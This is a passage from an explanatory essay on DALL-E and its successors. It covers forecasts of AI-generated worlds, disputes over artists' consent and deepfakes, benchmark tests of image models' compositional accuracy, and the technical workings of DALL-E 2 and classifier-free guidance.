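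Thompson had also described generated content as the next step beyond TikTok, in which an app could make new videos for each viewer instead of finding existing ones. OpenAI tried something close to this in the fall of 2025 with a Sora app for making and sharing generated clips. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* compared it to letting everyone be a TikTok creator. About six months later, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the app. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that the app seems to have used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it. The product Thompson imagined was technically possible by then, but his economic argument for it had not held up.

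The case for the metaverse also depends on whether people want one, and making virtual worlds cheaper to produce does not settle that. Thompson acknowledged in 2024 that the excitement of 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta, had "quickly fizzled into a punchline." He considered it an open question whether virtual reality would be a better reality for a meaningful number of people.

### Three meanings of "early step"

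DALL-E was an early step toward generated worlds in the sense that it came earlier in a sequence. The bird pictures of 2016 and the Doom experiment of 2018 were early steps in the same sense, so this gives no reason to single out DALL-E.

In a stronger sense, calling DALL-E an early step means that later systems took over its methods. They did so only in part. DALL-E 2 dropped the first model's image tokens and next-token prediction. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) traces DALL-E 2 through the company's diffusion research of April 2021 and GLIDE, a diffusion model from that November. Sora is a diffusion model built on a transformer, according to the OpenAI technical report that Thompson quoted, so it uses the same type of network as the first DALL-E but generates by diffusion, as DALL-E 2 does.

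The lineage of OpenAI's current image generators is harder to trace. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026. OpenAI described their successor, Images 2.0, as "GPT for images" but declined to say whether it uses diffusion, next-token prediction or a mixture. If it predicts tokens, its method is closer to that of the 2021 DALL-E than to that of DALL-E 2.

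The phrase can also mean that DALL-E was evidence that later systems were likely. The first DALL-E's success with GPT-3's method was a reason to expect similar methods to work for video, which also consists of images. It was much weaker evidence that they would work for interactive worlds.

Such evidence can also help bring about what it predicts by attracting investment. OpenAI warned in its document on the risks of DALL-E 2, quoted in Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), that demonstrating the technology's potential "could motivate various actors to increase their investment." Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that his side "started aggressively funding and supporting this space in summer of 2021." That was a few months after the first DALL-E, which is consistent with its having influenced him, but he did not name it as the reason.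 Competitors also influenced OpenAI. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers there were eager to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up.

DALL-E was therefore an early step in all three senses, though the claim is strongest for generated video and considerably weaker for worlds that respond to a user.

### Consent and copyright

Some of the most serious objections to DALL-E 2 and its competitors concerned their present use, not what such models might do later. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that the field had "all but abandoned" individual rights and consent. In her view, image generators were "essentially stealing artists' concepts without providing any recourse for the artists."

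Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator of fantasy games, became the best-known example. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* reported that his name was a more popular prompt than Picasso's. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reported that 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts contained it. People posted the results with his name attached, and these pictures began to displace his own paintings in internet searches. The generators used his work without his permission and also made it harder for clients to find him.

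*Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) describes two kinds of exploitation. Companies trained models on artists' work without permission, which the paper calls plagiarism, and profits then moved from the people who make art to those who own the models. One objector quoted in *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), a study of image generators in the game industry, said the tools "make plagiarism trivial and easy," because anyone can request any scene in a particular artist's style.

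Defenders answered that artists have always learned from each other's styles. Ramesh told VentureBeat that people wrongly imagine the model cutting and pasting from a database. He said that a model learns abstract representations of concepts during training and does not use the training pictures when it generates an image.

Ramesh's answer is relevant to whether a generated picture is a copy, but not to whether OpenAI should have asked before training on the originals, which was Mitchell's point. The comparison with human artists also leaves out scale. A painter who has learned Rutkowski's style still has to paint each picture, while a popular model can produce thousands of imitations in a day.

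The criticism has held up well. Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Someone then built a generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. In August 2026, *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* still described artists as often having little opportunity to keep their work out of training data, and ownership law as incomplete.

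The courts have not settled the matter either. In January 2023, three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and another company (*Andersen v. Stability AI*). In June 2025, in separate cases about text, two federal judges in California accepted AI companies' defense that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, though one of them warned that such training would often be illegal. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, so even if artists win over training data, people might still be able to imitate Rutkowski's style.

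This dispute could have affected Thompson's forecast, because video generators would probably have arrived later and cost more if courts had quickly required permission for every training picture. *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* noted in 2023 that copyright did not protect pictures made with these models, so a studio selling generated worlds might have been unable to stop others from copying the pictures.

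### Work and deception

Thompson imagined environments "not drawn by artists but rather created by AI," and presented this as an advantage because it would lower costs. Artists feared the same outcome. On jobs, Thompson and the critics largely agreed about where the technology was going but disagreed about who would benefit.

The launch post compares DALL-E 2, which could produce a "complete work," with Copilot, which helped programmers but could not then write a full program. Altman expected AI to make some jobs "not very relevant" but also to create many new ones.

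A few months later, a picture made with Midjourney, another image generator, won an art prize. The New York Times' *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* (2022) quoted a Twitter user who saw this as "the death of artistry." Others defended the winner, comparing the generator to Photoshop. That comparison fits some uses better than others. Newton suggested that illustrators could ask DALL-E for rough concepts before starting on a commission, and that people who could never afford an illustrator could now make their own comics. Neither use necessarily takes work from anyone, but an illustrator does lose work if a client accepts the rough concept and cancels the commission.

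The 2023 paper that introduced *Glaze*, a tool for protecting artworks against imitation by AI, includes a survey of 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. Of the artists, 97 percent expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 88 percent thought it would discourage new students. Twenty-four percent believed AI art had already affected their own job security, and another 53 percent expected it to within three years.

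These are expectations, and artists who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. The three-year period ended in early 2026, so it should now be possible to test the expectations against commissions and earnings. The number of images people generate is a poor substitute, since most of those images would never have become paid work. But the survey is good evidence that AI was already changing how artists behaved. One participant had lost the motivation to upload new art, and 55 percent of the artists in one group thought that reducing their online presence would significantly affect their careers.

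Deception is another problem that grows if the forecast is right, because convincing video can mislead people in more ways than a convincing picture can. In June 2022, Newton said he trusted OpenAI to enforce its rules but expected less scrupulous companies to offer similar tools. He noted that people were already making pornographic deepfakes to harass former partners, and asked how anyone would know what was real once most images online came from AI.

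Under OpenAI's strict early restrictions, DALL·E 2 rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The following year, OpenAI was still finding gaps. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that about 3,500 images in an early trial contained public figures, and that the model sometimes drew them when the prompt didn't name them. OpenAI responded with a longer list of blocked names and a filter that checks finished pictures.

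The rule on faces did not last. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better likenesses when people supply photographs, and one of its example prompts is for seeing what you would have looked like in the 1980s. OpenAI now relies on checks of prompts and images, and on invisible watermarks and metadata that identify a picture as generated. The watermarks and metadata can help an honest platform label a picture, but they do nothing about pictures from tools that leave them out, which was Newton's worry.

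Lawmakers have acted most clearly on sexual deepfakes. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including generated ones, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Generated video brought the broader problem that Newton had described. Sam Gregory, director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, told The Verge's Hayden Field that Sora had "normalized a world" in which people are unsure about what they see, whether casual comedy or footage of the conflict in Iran. He expected the consequences to outlast the app. It is hard to measure how much of this doubt Sora caused, since competing generators were also available, but critics had warned of this kind of harm four years earlier.

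### Bias and triviality

Two other criticisms are more directly relevant to the forecast, because they concern what a generated world would be like and whether it would be worth having.

Before the launch, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2. According to Machine Learning Times' *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don’t See*, they and OpenAI found that the model tended to draw white men by default, sexualized women and reinforced racial stereotypes. Vox reported that when OpenAI removed sexual pictures from the training data, partly to protect women, the model drew fewer women overall.

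In July 2022, OpenAI tried another approach by making the system show a more varied group of people when a caption mentioned a person, such as a "firefighter," without giving race or gender. In the company's evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the change could have been from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 8 percent to 96 percent. The company applied the technique to the system around the model, so the model's own associations may not have changed. Demographic bias was still among the risks OpenAI examined for DALL-E 3 in 2023.

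Bias of this kind does not make generated worlds less likely to arrive, but it matters more in a world than in a picture. The model uses its training data to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open, and a prompt for a city leaves open much more than a prompt for a firefighter, including who lives in the city, what work they do and what every street looks like.

The charge of triviality also applies to Thompson's conclusion, because in Hon's view the forecast could come true in every technical detail and still not matter much. Hon accepted that someone would soon connect a 3D engine to models that produce levels, objects and textures on request, but asked, "And then what?" Hon expected that there would be more bad content than before and that people would need machines to help them find the good parts.

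In September 2022, 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day with DALL-E. When OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in 2025, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026. By November 4, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the weekly figure at 4 billion. That is about 6,600 images a second, nearly 300 times the rate of September 2022.

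These numbers show that image generators were not a passing novelty, but they are weaker evidence of whether the pictures are any good. Many of the images made in that first week in 2025 were part of a craze for turning photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI's recent announcements also show flyers, product photographs and animated mascots, which are practical but modest uses. Hon's objection can hold even if image generators are very popular, and it becomes more pressing as the number of pictures rises.

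### Does talk of the future distract from the present?

Thompson's success in predicting video does not count against these critics, because none of them had claimed that generated video was impossible. Ghosh and Fossas thought that image generators could become a positive new medium if companies deployed them responsibly.

They could also object to what the forecast focused on. Mitchell told VentureBeat that the field's focus on modeling language and images "came at the expense of how best to acquire data." Vox reported that some experts wanted developers to pause new releases until ethics research had caught up. Enthusiasm about the next model makes such a pause harder to defend. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said the field still lacked standard ways to measure bias.

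Thompson's essay is a fair example of the shift in attention. He notes that DALL-E seemed "poised to compete with artists and illustrators," then turns to "another point of view," in which the same ability supplies a missing piece of the metaverse. He leaves most other issues to the existing discussion. That may be reasonable in an essay on business strategy, but a reader would learn little from it about the people whose pictures made the model possible.

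Forecasts can also help the critics' cause. Newton praised Thompson's essay as "prescient" and worried about deepfakes in the same article. Anyone who believed in 2022 that convincing video was coming had three years to prepare for an app like Sora. Gregory complained in 2026 that companies had not used the time well, and that without "real money, real investment, real will," things changed only for business reasons. OpenAI published a post about making Sora safer one day before it announced the end of the app.

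## 2022 to 2026: Can image models put the right things in the right places?

Thompson's forecast would fail if image models could only match words to familiar shapes and textures. In a generated city, drivers have to sit inside their cars, and a player who asks for a green car beside a red door should not get a red car. In 2022 many critics thought DALL-E 2 had learned what things look like but not how they fit together in a scene.

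### A red cube on a blue cube

The captions "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" use the same words but describe different pictures. A model that only checks whether a picture contains everything the caption mentions cannot choose between the two pictures, since both show a red cube, a blue cube and one thing on top of another. To draw the right picture, a model has to match each color to a cube and each cube to its position. Researchers call this the binding problem. Surge AI, a company that labels data and evaluates AI models, compared DALL-E to a "bag-of-words model," which ignores the order of the words in a caption.

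One correct picture proves little, because a model that ignored word order but always stacked one red and one blue cube would be right half the time. Five cubes in five colors can be stacked in 120 ways, so a model would rarely get the order right by chance. A good test therefore uses captions with many parts, or puts the same words in both orders and checks whether both pictures are right.

### Early tests of DALL-E 2

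Within weeks of the launch, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately difficult captions, with ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. The caption most like the two cubes described a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, and DALL-E 2 got it right once in ten attempts. None of the ten images for a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster was correct.

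When a caption named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew all of them, and it usually drew a requested property somewhere in the picture, though not necessarily on the right object. This is the pattern one would expect from a model that handles words well but word order badly. OpenAI had admitted the same fault in the first DALL-E, and its paper on DALL-E 2 discussed the red cube on the blue cube as a failure, as Marcus and colleagues noted.

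In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a report on the forum LessWrong, Swimmer963 (2022) came to a similar view after probably dozens of hours of use. Given a plain list of eight pieces of furniture and equipment, DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven and arranged them sensibly in a room. Given two characters with several traits each, it seemed to assign the traits at random. It coped when the characters differed in only one trait, such as hair color, but random assignment would often get that right too. Colors also spread to other parts of the picture, so a girl with pink hair was likely to get pink walls or clothes. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, by Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), examined a related fault, in which a single word plays more than one role in a picture.

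These were small or informal tests. Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a larger one in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They tested eight physical relations, such as "in," "on" and "under," and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping." For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, which gave 75 captions such as "a box on a knife." They took the first 18 images for each caption, 1,350 in all, and 169 people marked the ones that matched the caption.

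On average, people accepted 22 percent of the images, with 17 percent for physical relations and 28 percent for those with an agent. No relation did significantly better than 50 percent. Acceptance varied widely between captions. People accepted 87 percent of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11 percent for "a monkey touching an iguana." If DALL-E 2 had learned what touching is, the choice of subject and object should not matter so much. Conwell and Ullman suspected that it had simply been trained on many pictures of children with bowls. They also found that it easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon.

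Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested eight grammatical constructions with five sets of captions each. The accuracies in their appendix average about 30 percent and range from 5 percent for passive sentences to 50 percent for ambiguous ones. Some of the marking is harsh. For "the jar was broken by the man," they marked images of a broken jar without a man as wrong, although a human illustrator might draw only the jar.

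The reversed captions are the most informative part because each pair uses the same words, so vocabulary cannot explain a difference in results. All four pictures of a man watering a plant were right, and all four of a plant watering a man were wrong. Three of the four pictures of a mother combing a boy were right, but none of the four of a boy combing his mother were.

Leivada and colleagues concluded that the failures came from a "qualitative difference" between human language and current AI, not just from details of implementation. They pointed out that young children master these constructions, but a three-year-old who understands a sentence about who is chasing whom may still be unable to draw it. Testing eight constructions on a single model also cannot show that the next model will fail, and whether it would became the subject of a bet.

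### A bet on five prompts

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had predicted in June 2022 that such problems would go away "with a few months of future research." A commenter named Vitor replied that systems like DALL-E could not handle meaning that requires "an actual internal world model," and called the problem "AI-complete," as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on what the best image model could do on June 1, 2025. As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the five prompts asked for these pictures:

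1. A woman in a library, carrying on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth, in stained glass
2. A cat in a top hat and a man looking at it in a factory, as an oil painting
3. A child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
4. An astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on, as a 3D render
5. A red basketball in the hands of a farmer in a cathedral, as pixel art

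The model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, would decide.

Like the cubes, these prompts test binding. Early models drew everything in the fourth prompt but put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, because lipstick usually appears on people. Allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient, since a model that gets a prompt right only 7 percent of the time has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

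Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander claimed to have won the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, with robots in place of people because some models refused to draw humans. Readers objected that he was being generous, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had the company's professional labelers check the pictures. They accepted only the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the basketball was closer to orange than red, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer.

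Forecasters on Metaculus were also overconfident. In *AI image model bet in 2023* (2022), they gave a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that none did.

| Date of the pictures | Model | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
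| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2, according to Chen |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a LessWrong user |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5, according to Alexander |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the LessWrong user rejected only the stained glass picture, while Scott Alexander also thought the fox had no lipstick. They disagreed about whether this small detail was there even though the bet had written terms.

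ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, much better than one success in ten attempts, and this settled the matter. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won." Gwern was not a neutral judge, having argued in 2022 that known techniques would fix DALL-E 2's problems, but even Marcus accepted the result. Alexander had been right that ordinary progress would be enough for these prompts, but it took three years rather than the few months he had predicted.

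The next day, Marcus objected in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* to the larger claim that AI had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have prepared for them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, with errors such as giving the person two arms and the bear two heads. Alexander had also found a prompt that failed, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper with a particular headline and carrying a raven with a key in its mouth.

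Training on the public prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4o also succeeded with a prompt from Marcus that was not part of the bet, for a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That is very similar to a red cube on a blue cube. The prompts it failed on were also new, but they were much harder, so their novelty may not have caused the failures.

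### What worked and what failed in 2025 and 2026

The problem is now mostly solved for two objects. GenEval, a test from 2023, has 553 short captions about objects, colors, small numbers and positions, including captions with two objects in different colors. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people mark the results. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5 percent right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 93.1 percent, or 96.7 percent when a language model first expanded the captions. GenEval's automatic scoring had given Gemini only 75.4 percent without the expanded captions. It underrated a strong model, unlike the automatic scores from around 2020, which had made weak models look good.

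Kamath and colleagues then wrote 800 harder captions by combining words at random, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants." Each caption contained three to ten "atoms," their term for objects, attributes, numbers and relations. The best of eight models got every atom right for 35.8 percent of captions. Counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" were the hardest.

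Even a decent model could get a score like that. One that got each atom right 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get about 37 percent of such captions entirely right. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of work on negation, counting and spatial relations, concludes that accuracy on captions combining these demands is lower than the product of the separate success rates. Still, progress has been quick here as well. *CAST* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the openly available model FLUX.2-dev had a nearly perfect automatic score on 150 of the 800 captions.

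In October 2026, plain counting was no longer the main difficulty for the best models. *LogicVal* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored perfectly on most of its templates for objects and simple counts. The failures came when a requirement depended on a relation. A caption might require, for example, that every cube sitting on another cube be red. It does not say which cubes those are, so the model has to arrange the cubes and then color them accordingly. On the template of this form, Gemini scored 0.2 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 0. When a caption required two groups to be equally large, Gemini scored 1.0 but GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.2.

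Negation remains a weakness, at least in openly available models. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 211,200 images from 11 such models. The models got the color right 85.0 percent of the time for captions such as "a red cup," but only 31.3 percent of the time for captions such as "a non-red cup." The second request should be easier, because picking one of the test's ten colors at random would satisfy it 90 percent of the time. Mentioning red apparently makes a red cup more likely, even when the caption rules it out. When a caption combined two requirements with two prohibitions, no model succeeded more than 8.4 percent of the time.

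DALL-E 2 had made this mistake in 2022. Marcus and colleagues asked it three times for a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas. DALL-E 2 left the umbrellas out in eight of ten pictures the first time, five the second and two the third. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026, similarly found that models often draw things the prompt says to leave out. The best commercial models may be less affected, since LogicVal found that negation made some templates harder for GPT-Image-2 and others easier.

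*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is probably the hardest current test. Its 801 prompts have requirements that a person can check by eye, such as a boat's compass needle pointing at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, met every requirement in 23.9 percent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did so in 5.5 percent, though it had scored 96.7 percent on GenEval. OpenAI's models improved from 5.2 percent for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 percent for GPT-Image-2.5.

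Hu and colleagues chose prompts for being difficult for current models, so these scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show that models that reliably compose images from short captions are not yet reliable when a prompt sets precise requirements.

### Why the models improved

Gwern offered an early explanation in a reply to *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP to interpret the caption, and most of the wrong captions that CLIP had learned to reject were about something else entirely. CLIP could usually match a photograph of two cubes with its caption by the word "cube", so it seldom had to tell a red cube on a blue one from the reverse. Its text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers, was also small, with about 60 million parameters in the basic version, and it compressed every caption into a list of the same length, however detailed the caption was. The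 first DALL-E did not have this last problem because it could refer back to the whole caption.

Gwern therefore expected that replacing CLIP with an existing language model would help a lot. Within weeks, Google announced Imagen, which used a much larger text encoder, and advertised better composition and spatial relations. That supported the diagnosis, but Surge AI's verdict of one prompt in five a few months later suggests that a better encoder was not enough. Elfatairy and colleagues tried a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an encoder that other researchers had trained to recognize negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The comparison is imperfect, since some settings differed and the image model was old. But an encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" helps only if the image generator has learned to use the distinction.

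Better training captions could teach an image model to put objects in the right places. A model learns nothing about which cube is on top from a photograph captioned "my son's toys." OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on more detailed captions, and Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested it by repeating Conwell and Ullman's experiment. They had to reword 25 of the 75 prompts to comply with OpenAI's rules. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation they could compare. For "in," "on" and "near," people accepted more than 80 percent of its pictures, against less than 40 percent of DALL-E 2's. Fu and colleagues made sure that no language model rewrote the prompts first, so the improvement came from the image model itself. Since the two models differ in more than their training captions, the experiment doesn't show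 how much the captions contributed.

Language models can also help by rewriting the user's prompt. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, this raised the GenEval score of the image model Flux.1-dev from 73.1 to 95.3 percent without any change to the model. Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. They also had another language model, GPT-6 Astra, write a program that draws the picture. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a picture met every requirement.

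| Type of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results the model must work out, such as dice with a given total | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Quantities and precise measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| All prompts | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

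Rewriting prompts helped most when a language model could do the reasoning in advance. For example, it can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131, so the image model only has to draw them. Rewriting did not help with spatial and 3D reasoning, perhaps because the image model still has to produce the layout, however detailed the description.

The code that GPT-6 Astra writes can give every object explicit coordinates, as a rendering engine does. It can then put a red cube on a blue cube by giving the red one a greater height. The resulting pictures were less attractive, and most still failed.

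The third proposed cause is generation inside a language model. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that settled the bet, so the same network interprets the request and produces the picture. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Imagen 3, a separate image model, had already satisfied three or four of the five prompts. Among the open models that Elfatairy and colleagues tested, the best model that generates images at least partly token by token scored 31.4 percent, and the best diffusion model scored 31.3 percent. The token-by-token models had the two highest scores on single negated statements, however. Nobody outside the companies can isolate the effect in commercial systems, whose developers changed the data, size and design at the same time.

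### Understanding or wider coverage?

Better results could mean that models have learned what "on" means, or that their training data now includes more images of one thing on another. Conwell and Ullman proposed a way to tell, based on the idea that someone who understands a relation can apply it to any objects. If a model can draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, it probably succeeds at the first because it was trained on many images of spoons in cups.

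By this standard, DALL-E 3 had improved but did not fully pass. Fu and colleagues reversed 30 of their captions, for example changing "a tiger chasing a rabbit" to "a rabbit chasing a tiger." DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the reversed versions. It did almost as well on reversed captions with "near" and "touching," where the meaning stays the same, but much worse on those with "in," "on" and "chasing." It also did poorly on most captions that combined two relations. In *Don't ride this bike*, Marcus and Davis cite a follow-up study by Conwell, Ullman and a colleague that also found DALL-E 3 unreliable on relations and numbers.

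Fu and colleagues suggested that reversed scenes are rare in the training data. To check, they used a language model to estimate how likely each caption was as text, and compared this with how often people accepted the pictures. The correlation was only 0.09, which is weak support for their explanation, although a caption's likelihood may be a poor guide to how often such a picture appears online.

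More recent models handle some very unlikely reversals. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but it seems very unlikely that the training data covered this case. Kamath and colleagues provide better evidence. They combined words at random to make captions such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, and models still got many of the parts right. Models can therefore recombine what they have learned, and the claim that they only match words to textures no longer holds for short captions.

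Alexander thinks the remaining difference is one of degree. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he argues that what people call understanding is matching deeper patterns, and he compares a model's failure on a long prompt to a person trying to remember an instruction after hearing it once. He expects models to improve when they can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the model has the prompt available the whole time. The comparison also fits long lists of details better than it fits the compass on the boat, where the model has very little to remember but has to work out a direction.

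Paired captions would test this better than more lists of difficult prompts. If a 2026 model has learned what "on" means, it should draw a cup on a spoon about as reliably as a spoon on a cup, and the same should hold for hundreds of other pairs of ordinary and odd objects. A large remaining gap would suggest that the model relies on having seen similar arrangements in training.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that people would still easily find failures of composition at the end of 2027, and he attributed this to limits built into large language models. With about a year to go, his prediction looks likely to come true, though the captions now have to be much harder than "a red cube on a blue cube". His explanation looks weaker, since the system that scored best on GenOlympiad was a language model writing code.

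## 2022 and 2023: Image generators become parts of 3D and video generators

Thompson expected video to follow pictures because older media had arrived in that order. A technical link would be a better reason to expect it, because if engineers can build a video generator out of an image generator, advances in image generation also bring video generation closer.

In the fall of 2022, about six months after DALL-E 2, researchers at Google and Meta presented three 3D and video systems built on image generators. DreamFusion used an image generator to shape 3D objects. Make-A-Video added motion to an image generator, and Imagen Video was an extended image generator trained on pictures and video together. All three used diffusion, so they are more closely related to DALL-E 2 and its competitors than to the first DALL-E.

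### How DALL-E 2 works

Instead of drawing a picture token by token, DALL-E 2 relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which CLIP converts captions and images. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe two main parts. A network called the prior takes the caption and generates the embedding of an image that would suit it. A diffusion model called the decoder turns this embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024. For a picture x, a caption y and an image embedding z,

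P(x | y) = P(z | y) · P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor and the decoder supplies the second.

An embedding records roughly what a picture shows and leaves out much of the detail. When the team ran the decoder several times on the embedding of one painting, every version contained a clock, as the original did, but less important details changed.

The team also built a prior that worked like the first DALL-E. It reduced each embedding to 319 numbers, rounded each number to one of 1,024 values and predicted them one at a time. The diffusion prior gave better results with less training computation. The experiment compared the two methods directly, but only for one part of the system.

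The use of CLIP embeddings probably mattered less than the switch to diffusion. On a common score for MS COCO pictures, where lower is better, the first DALL-E got about 28, GLIDE (OpenAI's earlier diffusion model, without the prior) got 12.2, and DALL-E 2 got 10.4. People preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 70.5 percent of the time for the variety of its pictures, but only 48.9 percent for realism and 45.3 percent for matching the caption.

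DALL-E 2 gained that variety but lost some accuracy in composition, and did worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on a blue cube. To find out why, the team converted pictures of objects into CLIP embeddings and had the decoder restore them. The restored pictures often had the colors on the wrong objects, which suggests that the embedding does not record which color belongs to which object. Giving the decoder the caption as well helped little.

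Aditya Ramesh described another advantage of diffusion to VentureBeat. A diffusion model can easily fill in a missing part anywhere in a picture, because it works on the whole picture at every step, while the first DALL-E could only continue a picture toward the bottom right. Diffusion's ability to work on the whole picture later helped with video, where a model can work on all the frames of a clip at once.

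### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model may pay too little attention to its caption. An early remedy used a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push each picture toward the requested category. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier. During training, the program deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, so the same network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. During generation, the program computes both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

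ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, y) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

Here ε̂(xₜ, y) is the noise estimate for the noisy picture xₜ with the caption y, ε̂(xₜ) is the estimate without the caption, and w is the guidance strength.

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.5 with the caption and 0.3 without it, a difference of 0.2. If w is 0, the program uses 0.5. If w is 3, it uses 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, which is 0.5 plus three times the difference. The caption therefore shifts the pixel much further in the same direction.

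Stronger guidance makes pictures clearer and closer to their captions, but also more alike. With the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table," GLIDE's pictures converged on similar camera angles, colors and sizes as guidance increased. DALL-E 2's pictures stayed more varied because the embedding fixed these features before guidance affected the decoder. Very strong guidance also produces garish colors because it pushes pixel values out of their valid range.

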